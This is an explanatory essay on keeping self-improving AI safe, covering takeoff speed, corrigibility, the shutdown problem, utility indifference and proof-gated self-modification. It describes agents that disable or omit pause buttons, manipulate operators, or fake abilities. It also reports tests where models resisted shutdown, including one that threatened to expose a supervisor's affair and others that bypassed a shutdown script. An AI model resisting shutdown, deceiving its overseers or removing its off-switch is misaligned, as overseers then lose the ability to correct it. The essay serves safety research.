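| Kind of robustness | Safety must not depend on | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| To scaling up | The system not being too powerful | Developers add restrictions so that the best way to do a task is also the safe way, and a cleverer system finds a way around them |
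| To scaling down | The system being powerful enough | A system acts only as its simulated humans would approve, but it simulates them badly |
| To relative scale | The system's parts being equally powerful | One part proposes plans and another looks for faults in them, and the proposer learns to exploit the checker's blind spots |

The omnipotence test mainly concerns scaling up. Garrabrant suggests a similar check, asking what would happen if the system actually maximised whatever it is optimising for. Scaling down is a separate danger, because small errors can accumulate. If a decision depends on a chain of 50 simulated human judgements and each is right 99% of the time, the chain is right only about 60% of the time. Developers can deal with this more easily than scaling up, since they can often measure whether a component is good enough before they rely on it. They cannot similarly test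 a system far more powerful than any that exists.

Garrabrant is concerned partly because he believes that AI is still near the bottom of an S-shaped curve and that large differences in ability could appear quickly. But he concedes that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve and that developers may have to build an AGI without it. If they do, he wants them to do so knowingly and to be careful not to push the system too far.

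Relative scale was already in dispute in 2016, when Christiano, commenting on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asked whether a design also had to stay safe if one of its subsystems became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one. He expected the AI systems that design new AI systems to notice any large differences in power that arose, and he thought developers could say fairly precisely how large a difference was safe.

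Yudkowsky answered that the design should cover this case too. If the system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, it should detect the gap and limit A or suspend itself. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep the system safe otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe. Christiano was answering the insurance argument, although Yudkowsky was making the diagnostic one.

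The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because both depend on knowing how large a capability gap between proposer and checker is safe and how large the gap is now. Suppose the two start equally capable, the checker is reliable as long as the proposer is no more than twice as capable, and the proposer gains 5% with each change while the checker stays the same. The gap passes the limit at the 15th change. An automatic halt when the proposer reaches 1.5 times the checker's capability would stop the process at the ninth, and once developers can measure the gap, adding that halt takes little extra work. But a single change that triples the proposer's ability would pass both limits at once, so the system would have to measure each change before it takes effect.

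### Cost and competition

The self-suspending system is safe however fast it improves, but faster improvement makes it less useful because it spends more of its time suspended. If it gains 20 new abilities in every 365 days of operation, and its operators need five days to vet each one, it spends 100 days suspended for every 365 it works. A rival system that never stops gets 27% more working time. If new abilities arrive ten times as often, the rival gets nearly four times the working time of the self-suspending system.

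Commercial pressure would be strongest in a fast takeoff, when the pauses matter most. Operators could save time by vetting abilities in batches or approving broad classes of them, but each approval would then cover a larger and less familiar change. Bensinger is pessimistic about how companies behave under such pressure. He says they abandon promises at the first inconvenience, and that cautious developers cut more and more corners to stay competitive.

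None of this makes the omnipotence test a wrong standard for a design, but it does mean that a developer who meets the standard alone may lose to one who doesn't. A better detector would not prevent that. To prevent it, competitors would have to accept similar pauses, through regulation or agreement.

### Research for fast and slow takeoffs

It can be sensible to design for a fast takeoff and still work to prevent one. In a 2014 article, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford, argue that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well because safety researchers would know better what kind of AI they were dealing with. The danger would also be obvious to the public, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Several developers would probably have comparable systems, so the outcome would depend less on any one of them.

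They conclude that people who can influence the speed should generally push for a slower takeoff, but that safety research today should focus on fast takeoffs, because so little other work would be done in time. For example, if the world would complete 1,000 researcher-years of safety work before a fast takeoff and 200,000 before a slow one, one more researcher-year would add 0.1% to the total in the fast case and 0.0005% in the slow one. If the value of the work is proportional to its share of the total, the fast case should take priority unless it is more than 200 times less likely than the slow one.

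In the comments, a reader objected that a fast takeoff might be so nearly hopeless that extra work would achieve more elsewhere. The reply was that this possibility justifies only a modest adjustment, because nobody has strong evidence about how hard the problem is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, since the choice may itself affect the speed. They use the example of AGI that imitates the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But it might also find itself hard to understand, and so improve itself more slowly. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

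| | Transparent design | Brain-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if takeoff is fast | 30% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe if takeoff is slow | 10% | 12% |
| Overall risk | 18% | 15.8% |

The brain-like design is more dangerous than the other design at either speed, but it is safer overall because it makes the more dangerous speed less likely. A developer who compared the two only under a sudden jump in power would choose the wrong one. Developers can use the omnipotence test to find faults in a design, but not to decide which kind of AI the world should build first.

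Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that even technical researchers need a view on how fast AI takeoff will be. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk* (2022), he writes that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious beforehand than it did in 2022. People who already worry about it would do most of the research, and their job would be to solve the technical problem. If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems will appear first in weaker commercial systems, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. Researchers who plan ahead should then look for the problems that companies will neglect. For example, he expects companies to use their existing models to help evaluate new ones whether or not safety researchers suggest it.

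This is compatible with the omnipotence test, because choosing a research project is different from approving a design. Research also needs to start early even if takeoff is slow. If takeoff lasts ten years and the necessary research takes eleven, adding many more staff may not make up the missing year, since some steps depend on the results of others. The solution also has to reach everyone able to build such a system, and new ideas sometimes take decades to gain acceptance.

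### How much a slow takeoff would help

These disputes rest on a disagreement about what people could learn during a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the optimistic view that people would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, and would not have to get everything right in advance. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects no such period. He thinks researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that once they do, a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will suddenly emerge into an unprepared world.

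Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares take a third position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone whether takeoff is fast or slow. Bensinger notes that in the book's main disaster story, AI progress stalls at around human level. He says going slower would help only in the way that having ten years instead of one would improve an alchemist's chance of turning lead into gold.

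His illustration is a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. Tests of a general with 30 soldiers are little evidence of what he would do with 3,000. However slowly the army grows, it eventually becomes large enough that a coup could succeed, and nobody can have tested the general under that condition before. An AI developer might not know when the equivalent point was near. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, uses the example of human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually to three or four times their earlier size, which was enough to create an enormous gap in ability. We do not understand intelligence well enough to say where a similar threshold lies for AI.

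MacAskill accepts that the risk of an AI takeover is high, but he doubts anyone can be confident that all present work, including work done with the help of roughly human-level AI, will be insufficient. He favours many partial measures at once, such as ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

Shlegeris has replied to the argument about untested conditions by distinguishing the level of ability at which an AI begins to plot against its developers from the level at which its plot could succeed. If plotting begins well before success is possible, developers can study it and try out remedies on AIs too weak to do much damage. If it begins well after, they will have highly capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with the problem. Developers get neither advantage only when the two levels are close together.

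Whether the two levels are dangerously close depends on how fast capability grows. If they are three doublings apart, developers have three years between them when each doubling takes a year, but three hours when each takes an hour. So on Shlegeris's account, slow progress does make people safer, provided they use the time.

In a 2025 exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example. He supposed that 24 things change between the AIs that are safe to test and the AIs that could kill everyone. Observant researchers notice early signs of 12 changes, foresee and test for another six, and are surprised by the last six. He concluded that everyone dies if these surprises cause a third of the safety measures to fail, even though the other two-thirds still work.

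That conclusion holds if every measure is necessary. Another participant objected that developers should arrange the measures so that any one is sufficient. With five independent measures, each with a two-thirds chance of surviving, all five survive 13% of the time, but at least one survives 99.6% of the time. The independence assumption is weak, because an AI looking for a way past all five might well defeat them together.

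Shlegeris shares much of this concern. He says the transition is frightening mainly because the AI might be working against its developers, and he wants them to be confident by then that it isn't. That is close to what the non-adversarial principle requires. He thinks experiments on weaker systems have a reasonable chance of providing that confidence, but Yudkowsky thinks they do not, whatever the speed of the transition.

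## An AI that accepts being paused

A system that suspends itself whenever it gains an unexamined ability is safe only if it has no reason to avoid the suspension. A system that does have a reason might classify a new ability as an old one, or keep its score on a test just below the limit, and each improvement would make it better at this. Yudkowsky met this problem in 2001 and concluded that an advanced system would keep the improvements counter only if its own goals gave it a reason to.

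Researchers mostly study a simplified version called the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that does useful work, stops when its operators press a button, and doesn't interfere with the button beforehand. The button can stand for any signal to stop, including an automatic one from a system that detects new abilities in the agent.

### Why a capable agent avoids shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues give the standard account in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections, and list four conditions. The system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so it may build only corrigible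 systems.

The coffee-fetching AI of the previous section has a reason to break the first condition even if it doesn't fear death or feel hostile to its operators, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps that goal. If the AI learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it will judge the proposed correction by its current goal and therefore see it as a loss.

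Weak systems do not resist being paused by disabling a button, misleading an operator or building a second agent, because they cannot devise such plans. Their obedience is therefore poor evidence of how a system that can devise them would behave.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the argument proves less than its supporters believe. An agent that values human welfare among other goals may lose more by resisting than by stopping. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

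This reply makes safety depend on the agent's values being roughly right. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, warns that if an agent accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values can make the two adversaries. A request also gives less information to a system that has become more capable than the people making the request. After a large jump in ability, the system may conclude that they are mistaken.

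### Patches that move the problem

Suppose developers try to fix the coffee-fetching agent one fault at a time. They first reward it for having a working shutdown button. It maintains the button but stops anyone from pressing it. They then make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want to press it, which gives it a reason to talk them out of wanting to. Finally, they reward it for switching off when somebody presses the button, and it builds a second agent to fetch the coffee after it shuts down. Arbital lists these failures as examples of a general pattern, in which the reason to stay on reappears wherever the developers haven't blocked it.

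The button is part of the world, so a system that searches for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to find it, even though the developers might prefer an agent that never thinks about the button.

Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. A penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that don't meet the definition of deception, and a smarter agent will search more widely. They compare adding such penalties to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

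Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, expecting to correct it by showing displeasure. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to keep it from drugging people.

### Utility indifference

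In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Armstrong thought a superintelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard with only slight extra difficulty. But it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to whether the explosion happened.

Soares and colleagues put this into a formula. They give the agent a normal utility function, U_N, which scores how well it does its work, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which scores how well it shuts down. They combine the two as follows:

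- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses the button, U = U_S + *f*.

The correcting term *f* is the normal utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the shutdown utility it would expect if somebody did. The agent calculates *f* separately for each action it considers.

For example, suppose an agent's work is normally worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 0.3 chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent can disable the button, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9.

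| Action | Expected value without the correction | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (1 + 9) = 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 |

Without the correction, the agent gains 1.7 by disabling the button. With the correction, *f* is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anybody presses the button, and disabling the button would only waste effort. Once somebody presses it, the agent still shuts down properly, because *f* is fixed by then and only U_S depends on what the agent does next.

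A fixed bonus for shutting down would be simpler, but it has to fall within a narrow range. In this example, the agent disables the button if shutdown is worth less than about 6.7 and tries to get the button pressed if shutdown is worth more than 10. If disabling the button became so easy that it left the agent with 9.99, the lower limit would rise to about 9.97.

A gain in ability would upset the balance. Suppose the developers set the shutdown value at 9, and the agent then improves until its work is worth 1,000, or 900 if it disables the button. Leaving the button alone is now worth 702.7, so the agent disables it. With utility indifference, the correcting term would rise to match the gain, however large or sudden. The formula works equally well if a detector inside the system sends the signal and no human is quick enough to press the button.

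### Successors without a button

The formula fails on the condition that matters most for self-improvement. An indifferent agent has no reason to build the button into its successors. Suppose it can build one that obeys the button at a cost of 0.01 in normal value, or one that ignores the button and would do terrible damage if somebody tried to stop it:

| | Successor with a button | Successor without one |
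|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown value | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correcting term | 8.99 | 1,010 |
| Value if somebody presses the button | 9.99 | 10 |

The correcting term compensates the agent for the damage, so it saves the 0.01 and leaves out the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

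The agent isn't trying to escape control, and it would keep its pause button whenever doing so had no drawback. But over many changes to itself, even a rare inconvenience would probably lead it to drop the button. If 1% of changes made the button slightly inconvenient to keep, it would have about a 13% chance of surviving 200 changes. Making those changes more slowly would help only if somebody used the time to check each successor. Developers could require a proof that every successor keeps the button, but they would then be relying on the proof for protection rather than on the agent's indifference.

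A second flaw is that the agent can have a reason to get its button pressed after bad luck. Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves as though nobody ever will. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It expects 5 if it just watches, but 10 if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, because the coin has landed heads in every case where the button stays unpressed. An agent that can't reach its button might threaten to do something destructive after bad luck so that the operators press the button. A self-suspending system built this way could have a reason to fake a dangerous new ability whenever its work went badly.

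Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second flaw, but they considered the first harder to fix. Armstrong's version avoids it, but produces an agent that acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Ordering the agent to preserve the button above all else would not work either, since it might use all its resources to check the button repeatedly.

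*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down, accepting the risk that Armstrong's approach tries to remove. Operators would keep the off-switch out of its reach and let it earn shutdown by doing useful work. If it suddenly became able to escape their control, it would use the new ability to switch itself off, so shutdown would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. However, the AI might frighten or manipulate people into switching it off sooner. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem manageable, but it would be worst in a system that is very good at manipulation and still can't reach the switch.

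### Limiting what the system does

All these proposals try to give an agent the right attitude to its button. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* calls this directing and distinguishes it from two other ways to prevent harm. Limiting means the system does not think or act in areas where its developers haven't made it safe. Opposing means people try to stop a system from succeeding at something harmful it is trying to do.

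If it suddenly gained internet access, a directed system would use it well, and a limited system would leave it alone because nobody had approved its use. A system restrained only by opposition would use it in any way that served its goals, because the lack of a connection had been the only safeguard. Under the non-adversarial principle described earlier, opposition is therefore only a fallback, such as a lever that cuts the power if the system fails to suspend itself.

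The usual way to limit the system is whitelisting, applied here to whole areas of activity as well as single plans. Unlike a full suspension, whitelisting lets the system continue its approved work after a sudden gain in capability while people examine the new areas. It also applies to the system's thoughts, so if the pause button lies outside every approved area, the system should make no plans about it, although it may be hard to keep the button out of the system's general picture of the world.

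How much pausing for approval hinders a system depends on how often its work requires steps that developers haven't approved. Suppose developers have approved 95% of the steps that a system's jobs require. It can finish about 60% of ten-step jobs without asking for approval, but only 8% of fifty-step jobs. People most want an advanced AI for long, unfamiliar jobs.

A sudden jump in ability makes the delay longer. If a system became capable in 200 new areas overnight and its operators could vet two a week, they would need nearly two years to put all of its new abilities to use. The safeguard holds however fast the system improves because new abilities can be used only as fast as people review them.

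Developers must either approve or forbid self-improvement. If they forbid it, the system can't improve itself. If they approve it, each successor has to inherit the whitelist, but an agent that treats the list as an inconvenience has the same reason to leave it out of its successor as the indifferent agent has to leave out the button.

### Corrigibility that corrects itself

Christiano thinks an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences would preserve its corrigibility without any special formula. One of those preferences is that the agent should accept correction, and it switches off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need a perfect understanding of human values, because it is fairly easy to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them.

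Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any mistakes in them. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would instead try to give its successors the overseer's preferences, because it knows the overseer would want the agent's mistakes corrected. He therefore describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that if developers get close enough to the target, each generation will move closer to it, and a small initial error need not be fatal.

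As an invented example, suppose each generation halves the error it inherits and adds one new unit, and that an agent stops accepting correction once its error exceeds five. The error approaches two but never passes it, however many generations there are and however quickly they follow each other. Without the halving, it would pass five in the sixth generation. But if a single redesign added six units at once, the error would reach about seven, and the successor would stop accepting correction. Christiano's argument covers frequent and numerous changes much better than large ones, and he says it holds only as long as the systems don't jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

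Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees that nearby designs might tend towards corrigibility, but he doesn't expect it to emerge from satisfying people's immediate preferences. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the AI's overriding objective. The system would aim to empower certain people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. Any other goal of comparable weight would give it a reason to resist shutdown, just as fetching the coffee does. With no competing goal, a system that found a flaw in its own corrigibility would have a reason to report the flaw and help remove it, including in a successor.

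In October 2025, Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been essentially no empirical work on this. Harms has since abandoned his first mathematical definition of the goal, after noticing that an agent could score well on it by making the world terrible for nearly everyone. He still supports the general aim but has become more doubtful about the basin. Two systems can be almost equally corrigible yet have entirely different designs, so the last step towards full corrigibility may require a large change, and large changes are the most likely to push a system out of the basin.

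### An agent that ignores how long it will run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks developers may fail to give an AI good values or a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown. He wants a third line of defence that works even if the AI cares only about making paperclips.

He proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers a two-day life with more paperclips to a two-day life with fewer, but has no preference between any two-day life and any three-day life, however many paperclips either contains. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. People have them too. For example, someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either one.

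Thornley shows the effect with an agent that can pay one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because it compares the averages, but Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both columns. In general, it never gives up resources to change how long it will run, and since resisting nearly always uses some time or computing power, it almost never resists. It might still block the off-switch unintentionally, for example by building a paperclip factory on a convenient site that happens to contain the switch, so Thornley recommends several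 switches.

Thornley also considers whether the agent would modify itself to complete its preferences. Agents with incomplete preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off, and might rewrite themselves to prevent this. He replies that they can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, so they don't need to change.

His answer about successors is less reassuring. An agent that wants helpers can copy itself, and exact copies will be equally neutral about shutdown. To build a capable helper without this neutrality, it would have to do some training, which is difficult to do reliably and fairly easy for people to notice. This is a good argument about an agent that only wants helpers, but a self-improving system makes altered versions of itself by design and may already have a training process running for that purpose. The operators would then have to distinguish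 a harmful alteration from the many they had allowed.

Thorstad objects that agents of this kind would be less useful than ordinary ones. Researchers have trained simple versions to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game longer. These agents choose the short game about as often as the long one, even when the long one offers far more coins. If the short game were worth one coin and the long one 100, such an agent would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would always take the 100. Thornley thinks the loss would be smaller outside such games, because a real agent can rarely set exactly how long it will run. Such an agent can still invest, for example by giving up $1 today for $3 tomorrow when it might be running on either day.

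### Tests on current models

No leading model is known to use these formulas, but researchers have tested whether the models accept shutdown. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad reviews a larger experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took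 priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. He adds that the experiment used a single harmless task and that one model accounted for most of the resistance. The results are consistent with models trying to finish the task, although the classic argument for shutdown resistance requires only that.

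Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on a much larger scale. They took records of AI agents doing software work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten cutoff points. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers.

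Results were much worse when the models had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read, where the right response was to carry on. The table shows the results for the set of tasks with the highest failure rate:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Stopped for a fake request, no check available |
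|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If a model obeys every stop request, anyone who can add text to its input can stop it, but a model built to question these requests may ignore its operators. Requiring a secure signature on each stop request reduces both problems. An automatic detector that sends stop requests would need to sign them too.

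Checking the signature doesn't prevent every failure. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked it and received confirmation. Some models tried to finish first. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Other failures look like confusion. In 18.5% of the failures from the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

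Small failure rates matter for a system that must pause often. If it has a 1.4% chance of ignoring each pause request, and failures are independent, the chance that it ignores at least one of 50 requests is about 51%.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the programming tasks as tests, but rated the developer conversations about as test-like as records of real use. The 1.4% figure is therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour, at least for software work.

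These experiments measure whether a model stops when told to, which is only the first of the four conditions for corrigibility. A model that persuaded its operators never to send the request would get a perfect score in the experiments by Biyani and colleagues. Neither they nor Schlatter and colleagues tested whether a model asked to build a successor would keep the off-switch.

### Whether good behaviour survives a jump

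Yudkowsky doubts that good results on today's models predict how the same systems would behave after a large gain in ability. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle behind its obedience once it is more intelligent and draw some extreme conclusion from it. He also thinks that if developers keep trying training methods until one passes every test they can safely run, that method may still fail in the first situation where failure is fatal.

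Christiano replies that a well-trained agent would not treat corrigibility as a principle it could reconsider, because training would have shaped how it reasons. He adds that a smarter agent can better predict what its overseer would object to, so it should make fewer errors of this kind. But better prediction doesn't make an agent care about the objection, and a manipulative agent would find it equally useful. Christiano grants that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar conditions and cannot by itself protect against such failures.

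*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why a trained system might avoid shutdown. Training tests a system's goals only in the situations that occur during training. Any goal that fits the training and favours shutdown in some new situation can be changed by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the system could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, but it favours staying on if the system gives enough weight to the distant future. With nine such states, there are nine goals that favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown. If all were equally likely, the system would accept shutdown at most one time in ten.

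Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the ways an AI could generalise from its training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one before. Modern AI systems also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. He is right that the theorem gives no realistic estimate of how often an AI would resist. But it does show that success in training is not enough on its own. There must also be some reason to expect the AI to generalise correctly, and that reason has to hold in situations that only a more capable system would encounter.

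The experiments show no simple trend. In the test by Schlatter and colleagues, the most capable models resisted most, but in the later one some of the strongest models almost always complied when they could check the signature. Ordinary changes of setting also had large effects. Qwen's failure rate was 0.9% on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on the other, though the test formats also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

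A system that pauses at the first sign of a jump in its abilities has to accept only one suspension, rather than stay obedient indefinitely. Ideally, the suspension comes before the system has used its new ability to reconsider anything. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* (2025) claims that even a paperclip maximiser, if corrigible, would let an automatic safeguard stop it halfway through taking over the world, as long as the takeover was not instantaneous. If a single change brings both the new ability and a new attitude to suspension, there is no halfway point at which to stop the system, so the operators would have to catch the change before it took effect.

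## Requiring a proof before every change

To catch a dangerous change before it takes effect, operators need a gate, meaning a check that every proposed self-modification must pass. The strictest gate requires a mathematical proof that the new version has a stated property, such as never deleting its backups. If nobody finds a proof, the system stays as it is.

When a gate requires a proof before every change, the time between changes no longer matters, because a change proposed a millisecond after the last one must also wait for its proof. The number of changes matters less too. If the gate is sound, meaning it never approves a bad change, a thousand changes are as safe as one, because a correct proof leaves no small risk that could add up. A sound gate can still reject good changes; a gate that never does is called complete.

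A proof can also cover cases that nobody could test. A program that compares two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years, but a proof that covers them all may fit on a page. A proof requirement can therefore, in principle, handle large changes as well as fast and numerous ones, though its value in practice depends on what the proof establishes.

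### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas can refer to themselves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies the design as a "proof-carrying gate".

The machine's initial program has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, perhaps badly. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself. It reasons from axioms that describe:

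- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial program
- whatever the designers know about the environment, including probabilities
- the rewards the machine can earn and the costs of computing and acting
- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The program can contain a description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code. The search then runs in four steps:

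1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording what the memory contains, so no incorrect theorem can get in.
2. One of these programs also proposes a "switch program", which would rewrite the machine's code.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in the target theorem, *u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁), where *u* is expected utility.
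4. If it does, and *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine runs the switch program at *t*₁.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the expected utility of any better rewrite the machine might find later, because a machine that does not switch goes on searching. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. One rewrite would raise this to 11 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. Switching is worth 11,000 points, against 10,000 for never changing. But if the searcher is certain to find a rewrite worth 12 points an hour within 20 hours, waiting is worth at least 200 + 11,760 = 11,960 points. The target theorem is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

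Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal" if its axioms are consistent. The proof must also account for all later self-modifications, because their effects are part of the utility.

"Globally optimal" means that switching now is better than waiting for whatever this searcher might find later. The new program need not be the best one possible. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the machine will improve, because a machine that never finds a proof never changes. Schmidhuber's search method needs at most a constant multiple of the time that the best proof-writing program would take, but if that program has 100 instructions drawn from ten types, the constant is 10¹⁰⁰.

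Requiring a proof can also block good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss many provable ones. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either, but this is a weak reply because people adopt unproved improvements all the time by trying them out. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical difficulty is getting the required model and proof for a complex learning system, and they propose using statistical evidence instead.

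### Better by the machine's own measure

The target theorem concerns only the machine's own utility function, not safety. The machine may replace that function only if the change counts as an improvement under the current one. Schmidhuber offers this rule as protection against a bogus function that promises huge rewards for nothing. The rule protects a good utility function from corruption, but it makes a bad one just as hard to correct.

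Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which a machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever forever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon its lengthy preparations and start pressing. He uses the example to show that some target theorems are easy to prove, but it also shows how requiring a proof could go wrong. If the developers had installed the lever as a stand-in for useful work, an equally short and valid proof would lead the machine to press the lever instead of doing the work.

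If its utility function gives no value to a pause button, the Gödel machine would remove the button as soon as it could prove that doing so saved a little computing time or avoided an interruption. The result is the same as in the previous section, where an agent left the button out of its successor to save 0.01. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any change that provably makes things no worse, so it could remove the button without gaining anything.

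The proof requirement itself may not last. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite can be optimal by the utility function even if it destroys the proof searcher. Later changes would then need no proof, so the proof for that rewrite would have to cover the machine's whole remaining future. If that proof relied on a false axiom about the environment, it could be valid and the rewrite could still leave the machine worse off.

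### Löb's theorem and the successor

A parent can most easily prove things about a successor that behaves predictably. But people want a more intelligent successor because it will find actions that its parent couldn't. The parent therefore has to be able to trust how the successor decides without predicting each decision, a requirement that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the Vingean Principle.

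Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in a 2013 paper. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

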